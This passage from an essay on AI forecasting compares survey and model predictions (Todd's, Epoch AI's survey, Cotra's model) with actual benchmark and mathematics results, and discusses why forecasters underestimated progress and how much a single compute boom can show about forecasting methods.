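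The largest surprise was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. Second, he underestimated how much progress a small gain represents when scores are low. On a test whose scores follow a logistic curve, going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, which makes it about as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Todd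 had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, and about 13 too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. Todd's "almost everyone" describes his own set of questions better than forecasting in general. Even within that set, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

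### How much these cases can show

The five subfields, one large model and few dozen short forecasts are far from independent tests, because nearly all of them cover the same boom in spending and compute. If investors had lost interest in AI in 2015, the long waits in Hanson's survey might now look sensible and Cotra might look too optimistic. Any method that predicted less growth than occurred would have missed in the same direction, whatever its other merits.

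The boom since 2012 is still a useful test of whether to count years or inputs, because it is the longest recent period in which the two methods give clearly different results. Progress on language was much faster than a constant yearly pace allows, and faster compute growth explains much of the difference, at least if we go by Cardie's answer. This is evidence for counting inputs, but weaker evidence about which curve to use, because Cardie's and Mitchell's answers call for different curves and either researcher could have misjudged the starting point.

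A single date is weak evidence about a method. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, something that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance will have happened. But a well-calibrated forecaster who made ten such forecasts would see at least one outcome that unlikely about two times in three. Cotra's growth rates are more informative because they can be checked against every year after 2020, and her rate for algorithms proved too low well before anyone could judge the date.
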